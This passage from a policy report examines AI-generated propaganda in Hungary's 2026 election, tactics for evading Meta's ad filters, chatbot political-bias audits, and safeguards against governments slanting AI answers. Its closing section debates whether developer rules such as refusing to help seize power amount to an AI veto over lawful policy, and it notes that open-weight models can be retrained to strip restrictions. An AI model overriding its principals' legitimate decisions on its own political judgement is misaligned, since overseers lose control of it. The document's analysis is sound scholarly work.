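| Mi Hazánk (radical right) | 5.9% | 6 |

Turnout was a record 79.6%. Fidesz won only 10 of the 106 single-member constituencies. TISZA won 71% of the seats under an electoral system that had repeatedly given Fidesz two-thirds of them.

### What Fidesz and its allies made with AI

*Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the campaign's most prominent AI videos. The National Resistance Movement (NEM), a group the government organised to campaign on its behalf, published many of the most widely viewed ones.

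| What the video shows | Publisher | Plays on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| A cartoon fox warns animals living by the river Tisza about a new property tax | NEM | 28 million |
| A "TISZA Santa Claus" brings a family harmful gifts | NEM | 17 million |
| Ukraine's president watches users of TISZA's mobile app in real time | NEM | 10 million |
| Magyar mutters incoherently in a straitjacket | NEM | 7.4 million |
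| The president of the European Commission telephones Magyar with instructions | Orbán and NEM | 5.5 million |
| A girl waits for her father, whom soldiers capture and execute | Fidesz and its Budapest branch | 1.5 million |

Hungary has fewer than 10 million people, so the larger figures must include many repeat plays. Advertisements for the Santa video reached at least 1.9 million users.

Few of these videos depended on viewers mistaking them for real footage. The cartoon fox was obviously not real, and the posts with the telephone call and the execution disclosed that the videos were AI-generated. *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick*, by the fact-checkers Fülöp and Teczár (2026), describes such videos as emotional illustrations of a political message. The falsehood was usually in the message, such as the claim that TISZA would send young Hungarians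 to fight in Ukraine, so labeling a video as AI-generated did not correct it.

Other material was more deceptive. In October 2025 Orbán's campaign manager, Balázs Orbán (no relation), posted a video that made Magyar appear to announce pension cuts, using words that other people associated with TISZA had said. Pro-government media also promoted a supposed TISZA tax plan that appeared to be AI-generated, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary’s media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election*. A tabloid announced four million free copies of a special issue about the plan. A court temporarily blocked their distribution, but members of the government handed out copies. A court also ordered the pro-government news site Index to correct an article about TISZA's alleged tax plans, and Index complied only after the election.

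The opposition used AI too. An outlet linked to the Democratic Coalition, a smaller party, published six realistic AI-generated videos in which Hungarians living abroad said they would vote for Orbán and then laughed mockingly. Each had between 141,000 and 330,000 views by 10 March.

Anyone with a commercial video generator could have made most of this material. Fidesz's advantage from holding office was distribution through friendly newspapers, official pages and allied groups with large advertising budgets.

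### How the videos passed the advertising filters

NEM launched 76 advertisements for eight AI videos between 10 October and early December 2025. *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta removed 47 of them. Ten of those had run for less than an hour, but eighteen had run for at least a week. NEM made 30 versions of one advertisement that differed only in their target audience. Meta classified 21 of these versions as political but not the other nine.

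One video that NEM did not advertise had 28,000 views, while the eight it advertised had between 121,000 and 28 million each. Hunyadi and colleagues conclude that advertising was decisive. It probably mattered a lot, but NEM may also have chosen to advertise the videos it expected to do best.

Advertisers disguised political content. The cartoon named no politician. The government put Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's face on street billboards but not in the equivalent advertisement on Meta. Google approved a government advertisement claiming that "the West's puppets" wanted to raise taxes, and classified it as non-political.

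Other advertisers kept reposting their advertisements. In *The Enforcement Gap*, Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026) tracked four Facebook pages that ran 662 advertisements in one constituency near Budapest with about 76,000 voters. Two pages showed AI-generated scenes of war. The other two posed as supporters of small opposition parties and attacked the TISZA candidate. Both parties disowned the pages.

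One of the pages, "Dog Adventures", ran at least one advertisement every day for 50 days. In 111 of 116 cases, a new advertisement for the same video appeared within a day of an earlier one ending. At its peak the page ran 17 advertisements for a single video at once, so removing one hardly interrupted the campaign. Operators could also switch pages. After Meta removed one war video, it reappeared the next day on a day-old page, stayed up for almost four weeks and reached 76,831 users.

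Nobody has identified who ran the four pages. The fake supporter pages would have helped Fidesz's candidate, Justice Minister Bence Tuzson, by splitting the opposition vote, but this does not prove that Fidesz paid for them. Tuzson lost to the TISZA candidate.

Meta removed 61% of the advertisements that Political Capital reported to it. Google removed none of the 15 reported to it, although Meta had taken down nearly identical ones.

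### What Hungarians thought of the videos

In late March 2026 the polling firm Medián interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone for Political Capital. Demény and colleagues report that 73% had seen political videos on social media that they believed AI had generated or altered. Of those, 52% had sometimes been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% had believed one and later learned it was fake. Ninety percent of all respondents considered such videos unacceptable in politics.

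The 37% leaves out people who believed a fake and never found out. This problem also affects the party comparison, in which 88% of TISZA supporters but only 53% of Fidesz supporters had noticed such videos. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer of them or recognised fewer as AI.

Disapproval of AI videos did not necessarily cost Fidesz votes. Nearly three in ten registered voters backed the party in April. Even if every respondent who did not object to AI videos supported Fidesz, about two-thirds of its supporters must have objected, and they probably voted for it anyway. The survey also asked about AI videos in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of the opposition's.

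### What the advertising halt changed

In the first nine months of 2025, government bodies, Fidesz politicians and their allies spent €9.2 million on political advertising on Google and Meta, 87% of all such spending in Hungary. TISZA spent only about €130,000 on Meta's platforms in the same period. The halt in political advertising therefore took away a tool that Fidesz had used far more than TISZA.

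Most political advertisements disappeared, but Fidesz and two opposition parties still ran 457 in the first six weeks of 2026, according to EDMO, a European network that monitors disinformation. To reach people in other ways, Fidesz created two networks of supporters, the Fight Club and the Digital Civic Circles, to like and share its posts, and ran more than 4,000 advertisements to recruit members, as Euronews (2026) reported. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) also describes a network of about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles that liked Fidesz politicians' posts.

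These substitutes worked poorly. Telex's *We were deceiving ourselves*, an investigation based on nearly twenty anonymous sources with knowledge of Fidesz, describes a politician who met the recruitment quota by signing up one of their children and an 80-year-old neighbour. Fidesz politicians posted twice as much as TISZA's, but TISZA candidates reached two to three times as many people. Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts between mid-January and mid-March drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's.

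Analysts think the halt narrowed the gap because a party can buy advertising space more easily than enthusiasm. Ágnes Urbán, director of the media research group Mérték, told Teczár (2026), in *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*, that the importance of the change was "hard to overestimate". Péter Krekó, director of Political Capital, agreed that the halt made conditions more equal, but pointed out that Fidesz had spent more on online advertising than any other party in Europe in 2024 and still did worse than it had hoped.

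The order of events supports Krekó's caution. In June 2025, while Fidesz could still advertise freely, 42% of Hungarians already expected TISZA to win and 38% expected Fidesz to. The advertising halt therefore did not create TISZA's lead, though it may have helped to preserve it. Fidesz's support began to recover slowly that summer, but the recovery was over by the end of the year. This may be because Fidesz lost its advertising in the autumn, or because the tax cuts and cheap loans Orbán had announced impressed voters only briefly.

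The engagement figures also don't establish how much the halt mattered. Popular politicians attract more reactions, so TISZA's success on Facebook was partly a result of its lead.

### Why did Fidesz lose?

Fidesz won 135 seats in 2022 with much the same media system. Captured media alone therefore cannot explain why it won then and lost four years later. Several other conditions had changed:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
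|---|---|---|
| War in Ukraine | Began weeks before the vote | In its fifth year |
| Main challenger | Péter Márki-Zay | Péter Magyar |
| Political advertising on Google and Meta | Allowed | Officially halted |
| AI videos | Not a major feature | Used heavily by Fidesz |

**The economy and corruption.** Urbán was impressed by the accuracy of forecasts that used economic data and largely ignored propaganda. But Social Europe (2026) points out that stagnation, corruption and poor public services were not new. In earlier elections Fidesz had managed to blame them on Brussels, migrants or the financier George Soros. This does not rule out the economic explanation, because discontent can build up over 16 years, but it leaves open why the old excuses stopped working.

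Guriev and Treisman's theory offers part of an answer, since propaganda works less well on matters that people experience directly, such as prices and hospitals. By the same reasoning, Fidesz's warnings about war should have worked better, because voters could not easily check them. Yet the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. Perhaps voters could judge the warnings by experience too, because four years had passed without Hungary being drawn into the fighting.

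**A credible challenger.** In 2022, Márki-Zay suggested that Hungary might give Ukraine military aid if NATO decided on it, and Fidesz used the remark to claim that the opposition would take the country to war. Telex reports that a Fidesz team of 15 to 20 people searched Magyar's speeches for a similar remark and found nothing useful. In early 2025 the government tried to draw him into a dispute over its ban on the Pride parade, but he refused to engage.

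Orbán had also benefited from a widespread belief that nobody else could govern. By June 2025, 53% of Hungarians considered Magyar a competent potential prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán. Economic discontent and a good challenger are compatible explanations for Magyar's victory, because discontented voters need someone to vote for. It is unclear whether a weaker candidate could have won with the same discontent.

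Political Capital argues that Fidesz repeated and escalated its warnings about war until they persuaded only its own supporters. In Political Capital's survey, 78% of government supporters believed that Ukraine and the West wanted to pull Hungary into the war, but 62% of all respondents rejected the idea. Krekó told Teczár that in 2022 more than half of voters had believed that an opposition victory would send Hungarian men to the front.

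Fewer people evidently believed this kind of warning than before, but it is unclear whether repetition was the reason. Voters who had moved to TISZA for other reasons would also have stopped believing what Fidesz said about it. Urbán suspects that the propaganda backfired by driving its opponents, especially young people, into politics. Record turnout is consistent with this, but it could have had other causes.

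Political Capital also drew the opposite conclusion in an April 2026 paper, which treats Fidesz's 36% of the vote as a sign that the campaign had a significant impact. The vote share cannot support either conclusion, because nobody knows how Fidesz would have done without the campaign.

**Early exposure of smears.** Magyar often warned supporters about attacks before they came, sometimes using leaks from inside Fidesz's communications operation. Journalists also reported on planned Russian interference before the vote. Warnings have made persuasive messages less effective in experiments, so these probably helped. It is hard to judge how much, because some of the attacks never came and others may have been weak anyway. Fülöp and Teczár found that the Russian fakes they examined were too far-fetched even for pro-government media to repeat.

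Fidesz's leaders relied on misleading polls. A few days before the election, Századvég, the government's leading research institute, told Orbán that Fidesz was two points ahead. Fidesz lost by more than 19 points. In early March, even the institute's pessimistic forecast gave Fidesz 54 constituencies, but it won 10. Campaign staff also attributed TISZA's rise to Magyar's skill with Facebook, so they spent more on social media and did little about the discontent behind that rise.

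This resembles the dictator's dilemma, except that Hungarians were not hiding their views. Independent pollsters published TISZA's lead, but Fidesz's leaders preferred a source that showed otherwise. They still had some warning. In mid-2025 the previous campaign manager, András Gyürk, told Orbán that his methods could not win the election and resigned, and in January 2026 the team changed its message because its support was not growing. Bad polls may explain why Fidesz adapted poorly, but not why voters left.

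The timing suggests that discontent and a credible challenger were the main causes of Fidesz's defeat. TISZA had overtaken Fidesz by mid-2025, before the advertising halt, the best-known AI videos and the misleading final polls. These could have changed the size of the defeat, but they came too late to explain why Fidesz lost its lead.

### How far the Hungarian case goes

Fülöp and Teczár argue that nobody can prove how much disinformation contributed to an election result. Hungary had no comparable group of voters who experienced the same campaign without AI videos. Fidesz might have done better without them, or it might have lost even more heavily.

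Researchers may be able to estimate the advertisements' effect by checking whether Fidesz's vote fell less in the constituency that the four Facebook pages targeted than in similar constituencies nearby. Tuzson's defeat alone is weak evidence that the advertisements failed, because Fidesz candidates lost almost everywhere. The comparison would be imperfect, since Tuzson, as justice minister, may have attracted or repelled voters for reasons unrelated to the advertisements.

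Most of the detailed evidence comes from Political Capital, whose researchers designed the survey, catalogued the videos, counted the advertisements and wrote the main account of why Fidesz lost. Krekó co-wrote several of these studies and is one of the two experts Teczár interviewed. The international observers and Telex's sources confirm important findings, such as the unequal conditions and the leadership's false confidence, but they did not measure the effect of AI on votes.

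Fidesz also used AI to make campaign material, not to control what chatbots told voters. Its videos were public, so journalists could criticise them, opponents could mock them and Magyar could warn people about the next one. If a chatbot had left out a corruption scandal, most of its users would not have known to object. The 90% who disapproved of AI videos knew such videos existed, so their reaction is a poor guide to how voters would respond to slanted answers they did not notice.

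## Safeguards and whether they would hold

Voters who do not notice slanted chatbot answers have to rely on safeguards, but the government that gains from the slant may control those safeguards. A useful safeguard has to block at least one of the four routes (purchasing, licensing, direct control and influence over training text) and stay in force when the government wants to remove it. It should also have some record of working.

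| Safeguard | Routes it covers | Could the incumbent remove it? | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's-length purchasing rules | Purchasing | Yes, often by decree | Little |
| Independent public assistant | Direct control | Yes, usually with a new law | None for AI |
| Disclosure by companies | Purchasing, licensing | Partly, with secrecy orders | Some, from social media |
| Audits from abroad | All four, by exposing slant | Hardly | They find slant, but companies may not correct it |
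| Many suppliers and open-weight models | Purchasing, licensing | Partly, by blocking services | Some, from television |
| National courts and election authorities | Purchasing, licensing | Over time, through appointments | Mixed, and often late |
| EU media and AI law | Purchasing, some direct control | Not alone | Little so far |
| Developers' rules on seizures of power | Purchasing, direct control | Not directly, but it can change supplier | One costly refusal, over weapons and surveillance |

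Purchasing rules and public assistants depend most on the executive's goodwill, while foreign audits, the EU's court and copies of a model that people have already downloaded depend on it least.

### Purchasing rules and public assistants

Executives write many purchasing rules themselves. The neutrality requirement for American federal agencies, for example, comes from an executive order that any president can revoke. Under an arm's-length system, a body outside the executive would instead test models for political neutrality. It would write the test questions, swap the parties' names to check that a model treats them alike, and publish the results. Agencies would still choose among the models that passed, and a supplier could appeal to a tribunal before the government excluded it.

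EPIC and its partners objected to the federal draft clause because it would let the government judge suppliers by standards it had not defined. An independent tester would still have to define those standards, but it would not be seeking re-election.

Ministers could fairly object that voters chose them, not a testing board, to spend public money, but the board's remit can be limited to how a model treats parties, candidates and the government's record. A bigger problem is that the government could abolish the board. It can do so by decree if the board was created by decree, and even a law offers limited protection when the ruling party controls the legislature.

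The rules for public broadcasters offer a model for government-run assistants. The European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 EU law, calls for a transparent and impartial process for appointing public media executives and for objective funding procedures, according to Telex's *European Commission launches infringement procedure over conditions in Hungarian media* (2025). A legislature could apply similar rules to a public assistant and require its operator to publish the system prompt and the list of pages the assistant may use.

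Suppose a nine-member board runs the assistant, and three seats come up every two years. A new government could fill three seats in the first round but wouldn't have a majority until the second, between two and four years after taking office. A government that won a second term would control the board.

Formal independence did not stop managers loyal to the government from running Hungary's public broadcaster. But capturing a board takes time and leaves a public record, whereas America.gov stopped answering a question about the 2020 election overnight. Restricting an assistant to practical guidance would also leave a government less to capture.

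### Disclosure of government requests and system prompts

Companies can reveal a government's demands without its cooperation, unless the law forbids them to. In its report on political speech, the Oversight Board recommends that AI companies:

- disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training until after release;
- publish a policy on demands that conflict with international human rights law;
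- tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has caused a refusal or influenced an answer, and name the country and the restriction;
- give the businesses and governments that build on a model standard documents about its risks.

Social media companies have already done some of this. At the request of its Oversight Board, Meta began in 2024 to tell users when it removed their posts because of a government request, and it published evidence that the notices reached them. For chatbots, the notice would have to come from the company's records, since a model's own explanation for a refusal is unreliable.

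The recommendations do not mention publishing system prompts. Anthropic publishes the prompt for its Claude app, which includes instructions to give balanced political answers (Anthropic, *Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). A dated log of changes would be more useful than the current text alone. With such a log, outsiders could have checked whether America.gov's instructions changed between its two answers about 2020.

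An AI company's openness does not cover everything customers build with its model. Businesses that use Claude through the API can write their own prompts and need not follow Anthropic's standards of even-handedness. If a ministry built an assistant this way, a separate rule would have to require it to disclose its prompts. Filters and post-training would also stay hidden unless the rule covered them.

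A government that can order a company to slant an AI system's answers may also be able to order the company to keep quiet about it. A court can review a formal secrecy order, but pressure applied in conversation leaves no document to review or disclose. The Board therefore wants user notices to cover informal pressure too, but that depends on the company's willingness to annoy a government.

There may often be no request to disclose. Board member Nicolas Suzor thinks carelessness by developers, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the differences the Board found (*An Export We Don't Want*). The Board therefore also asks companies to check their training data, tuning and safety tests for restrictions that models have learned unintentionally. This is its only proposal that directly addresses influence over training text.

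The executive can also abuse disclosure rules if it enforces them. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy against companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, objects that the FTC relies on a vague idea of what consumers expect and that all but one of its examples are hypothetical. Officials could use such a vague standard against a company whose model criticised the president. A fixed list of documents that every company must publish would leave officials less discretion.

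### Audits in national languages

An auditor abroad can test a chatbot without the government's permission. About three weeks before Hungary's election, the Berlin-based Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in Hungarian. Its report *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) describes how researchers gave the chatbots lists of views that exactly matched the positions of Fidesz or TISZA, asked whom to vote for, and repeated each request ten times.

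| Views in the request | ChatGPT identified the matching party | Gemini identified the matching party |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz | 50% | 100% |
| TISZA | 0% | 10% |

When researchers gave ChatGPT TISZA's views, it named the small Democratic Coalition as the closest match half the time. It also discussed parties that were not standing in the election. When the researchers asked for percentage matches, it included a score for Fidesz in 90% of its answers but never one for TISZA, which went on to win 56% of the vote.

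Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. A chatbot that picked TISZA a quarter of the time would still never pick it in about 6% of ten-attempt tests. But the gap between the two parties in Gemini's answers is unlikely to be due to chance. Liberties did not establish the cause, but TISZA became prominent only in 2024, so the models had probably learned much more about older parties. An incumbent can benefit from that kind of gap without doing anything to create it.

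The tests that AI companies run on their own models would probably have missed this problem, because they concentrate on the United States. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's article describe two of them:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics |
| Method | Makes requests from two opposing sides | Asks about each topic from five political angles |
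| Signs of bias | Unequal help, missing counterarguments, refusals | Dismissing or amplifying the user's views, stating opinions, one-sided coverage, refusals |
| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any political bias. That could still be up to 100,000 in every billion, and the rate is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. OpenAI also left out answers that use web search, where a government could influence what the chatbot finds.

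Good test results on politics in a model's home country do not guarantee that it will treat other governments fairly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests in Anthropic's test, but it refused 59% of the Oversight Board's requests to criticise the authorities in restrictive countries.

The choice of grader matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, more often than human graders did in a similar test. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one was polite but did not do what the user had asked. A grader needs to count it as bias when the government's critics get polite evasions while its supporters get help.

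### What counts as neutral?

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Its test checks for similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence on both sides. This works well for abortion or gun control, where people disagree about values, but badly when they disagree about a government's record.

In the earlier example, a government promised 40 hospitals and opened 12. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that it kept its promise, and another asks for an essay arguing that it broke it. An honest model will find much better evidence for the second essay and could lose marks for the difference. A developer who trained the model to remove that difference would help the government defend a bad record.

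Auditors can reduce this problem by checking factual answers against the public record and testing for equal treatment only where values are in dispute. Someone still has to decide which questions are factual and which are disputes over values. Publishing the questions lets critics challenge those decisions, but it also lets developers train their systems to do well on those questions.

Companies also have commercial reasons to choose a definition that pleases officials. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Whatever its motives, Anthropic also released the questions and grading instructions, so researchers elsewhere can adapt them to their own languages and parties.

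An audit cannot force a company to fix anything. In Brazil, most chatbots were still ranking candidates two months after a ban, even though an outside institute was testing them. Audits are more likely to have an effect when a court, a regulator or a large group of customers will act on the results.

### Plural supply and open-weight models

Independent suppliers help only if people can reach them. Peru's small Channel N helped bring down Fujimori's government by airing a tape that the bribed channels had not aired. A government can block foreign chatbots, but it cannot easily delete an open-weight model from every laptop that has a copy, though these copies contain no information about recent events.

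Publishing a model's weights does not make it neutral. The Oversight Board ran two open-weight DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, on Google's cloud service and asked them for yes-or-no opinions about governments and leaders. Among the answers that gave an opinion about China, all 60 from V3 and 84% of the 56 from R1 favoured the authorities. For Turkey, only 2% of R1's answers did.

Governments can retrain open-weight models too. Waight and colleagues made Llama 2 more favourable to China by retraining it on only 6,400 scripted articles. A state that cannot afford to build a model can therefore have a capable assistant without depending on a supplier that might refuse its instructions. This makes direct control cheaper and is a serious drawback of publishing weights.

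The government still has to get people to use its version of an open-weight model. If citizens can choose other versions, critics can offer one retrained to undo the government's changes. Researchers have already reduced R1's political refusals by retraining it. But open weights may help the government more than its critics if it can block the alternatives. Even unrestricted choice does little if few people look for other sources, as the experiment with students in Beijing showed.

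### Courts and election authorities

A court can overturn a decision that a minister would not withdraw. On 26 February 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by stopping the radio station Klubrádió from broadcasting on its Budapest frequency. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had brought the case (Agence Europe, *CJEU rules Budapest infringed European right to media freedom*). Hungary had to comply or risk financial penalties (Mazzantini, 2026, *EU Court of Justice again rules against Orbán’s Hungary*).

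Orbán's government could not pack that court as it might a national one, but the ruling took about three years and came less than seven weeks before the election. The American rulings on Anthropic came about six and seven months after the government acted, and they conflicted. A court may not rule until after an election is over or a small company has closed.

Temporary orders can limit the damage, but only if officials obey them. During the campaign, members of Hungary's government handed out a tabloid that such an order had blocked.

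Courts are also better at handling some routes than others. A company knows when it has lost a licence or a contract and can sue. Someone who receives a slanted answer from a ministry's assistant rarely knows there is anything to complain about, and nobody has an obvious legal claim against training text that favours the government.

Election authorities can act faster, and independent ones such as Brazil's electoral court do not need a minister's approval. But their power to order quick changes to chatbots becomes dangerous if the incumbent gains control of appointments. Laws that grant this power should therefore protect the authority's members from dismissal and require it to publish its orders.

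### The Media Freedom Act and state advertising

For years, Hungarian governments used state advertising to reward friendly outlets. Since 8 August 2025, Article 25 of the EU's Media Freedom Act has required public bodies to award such advertising through open procedures and by criteria published in advance. Each year they must also disclose how much they paid each media company or online platform and, with some local exceptions, which business group it belongs to. A national regulator or another independent body monitors the spending.

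The article covers AI companies only in part. It applies to advertising and to service contracts with media companies and online platforms, but a company that only makes a chatbot may be neither. It also leaves the EU's ordinary rules on public contracts unchanged, so it is not a general ban on choosing a supplier because of its model's political answers.

Enforcement of the European Media Freedom Act was slow in Hungary, where the Act was most needed. Hungary's government, the only one to oppose the Act, asked the EU's court to annul it. The case was still pending in January 2026, according to Liberties' *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026). Mérték Media Monitor's *Monitoring the implementation of the European Media Freedom Act* (2026) found that, when the group completed its report, the Commission had taken no steps to make Hungary comply.

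On 11 December 2025, the European Commission opened a case against Hungary over state advertising, public media and other matters, according to MFRR's *IPI welcomes EU legal action over violations of European Media Freedom Act*. Hungarians voted the government out four months later, probably well before the courts would have settled the case.

The Act also relies on national regulators, which a government may already control. But the Commission can challenge a national regulator's decisions in the EU's court, as it did over Klubrádió. If public bodies publish the advertising figures the Act requires, journalists can look for sudden shifts without waiting for a regulator.

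### The AI Act's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act classifies systems meant to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. Its *Recital 62* cites "undue external interference with the right to vote" as one reason. That phrase describes interference by a foreign power better than interference by a country's own government, although the category covers both.

High-risk status does not ban a system. Its provider has to manage risks, keep technical documents and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives most of the current dates, and datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the last:

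| Duty under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form, for systems already on the market by August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for election systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

France is due to elect a president in spring 2027, before the high-risk duties apply.

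Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider specifies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explains that it does not matter who uses the system or whether it changes any votes. A chatbot that a party uses to persuade voters is high-risk, and so is a system that asks about a voter's opinions and then recommends parties. A politically neutral chatbot that an election authority uses to tell people where to vote is not high-risk.

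This test works for a campaign that openly seeks votes, but it may miss a government that doesn't admit to seeking them. For example, a ministry could describe its assistant as a guide to public services while secretly instructing it to omit hospital waiting times. The assistant's stated purpose would have nothing to do with elections, and the omission would be even harder to classify if the ministry called it a benefits policy.

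General chatbots also may or may not count as high-risk. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of democracy organisations, reports that the Commission's draft excludes chatbots from this category if they have sufficient safeguards, such as clearly refusing to give voting advice. Chatbots without such safeguards might be included, but EPD finds the draft unclear about how broadly this applies. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

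Nearly 5% of voters surveyed before British local elections had already used a chatbot to help decide how to vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters*. Given the uncertainty, a cautious company might try to stay outside the category by stopping its chatbot from comparing parties and sending users to the parties' websites instead. That would protect users from the kind of bad advice Liberties found, but it could also make a new party harder to discover.

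The Commission's draft describes the AI Act as product safety law and leaves covert manipulation to the rules on political advertising and to the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce risks to elections. Liberties wants the Commission to classify ChatGPT and Gemini as very large search engines under the Digital Services Act. Their providers would then have to examine risks to elections even if nobody had designed the chatbots to influence a vote.

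### Developers' rules against seizures of power

Some AI companies set their own limits on political misuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and a free press can still check the power, and whether those involved are acting openly. Anthropic wrote the document for its general models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Governments may buy specialised models for the most sensitive work.

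Davidson and colleagues want limits on what AI systems will do to be included in both training and government contracts, and they want outsiders to check the systems for secret loyalties. They also propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. The executive could abandon its own purchasing rules, but a limit trained into a model would remain until someone retrained it.

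These rules give companies political power. Suppose a government with a two-thirds majority lawfully rewrites the electoral system in its own favour. Some citizens would call that an illegitimate seizure of power, while others would say they voted for it. A model that refused to draft the law would be applying the judgement of an American company, which the country's voters could not remove. If the whole civil service depended on that model, the refusal could amount to a veto.

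Companies can reply that refusing to help is different from governing. The officials who resigned rather than carry out Nixon's order in 1973 also lacked an electoral mandate, and the president could still find someone else. A narrow, published rule that also binds the company is easier to defend than a general right to judge policies. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with coups, where the case for refusal is much clearer than in a dispute over electoral law.

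Competition limits a company's power but also weakens the safeguard. With ten suppliers, no single company has a veto, but the government needs only one that will obey. The government can also retrain an open-weight model to remove the restriction. The safeguard would be most effective if all the best suppliers adopted it, but the objection about their political power would then also be strongest.

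Anthropic's dispute with the American government is evidence that a company may keep a restriction despite serious consequences. But the dispute was about weapons and surveillance, so it does not show what would happen if a president asked a model to help him stay in office illegally. Rules against seizing power would probably not prevent everyday political slant in a model's answers. A model that refuses to plan a coup might still follow a ministry's instruction not to discuss hospital waiting times, because the instruction looks like a routine decision about which topics a public service should cover.
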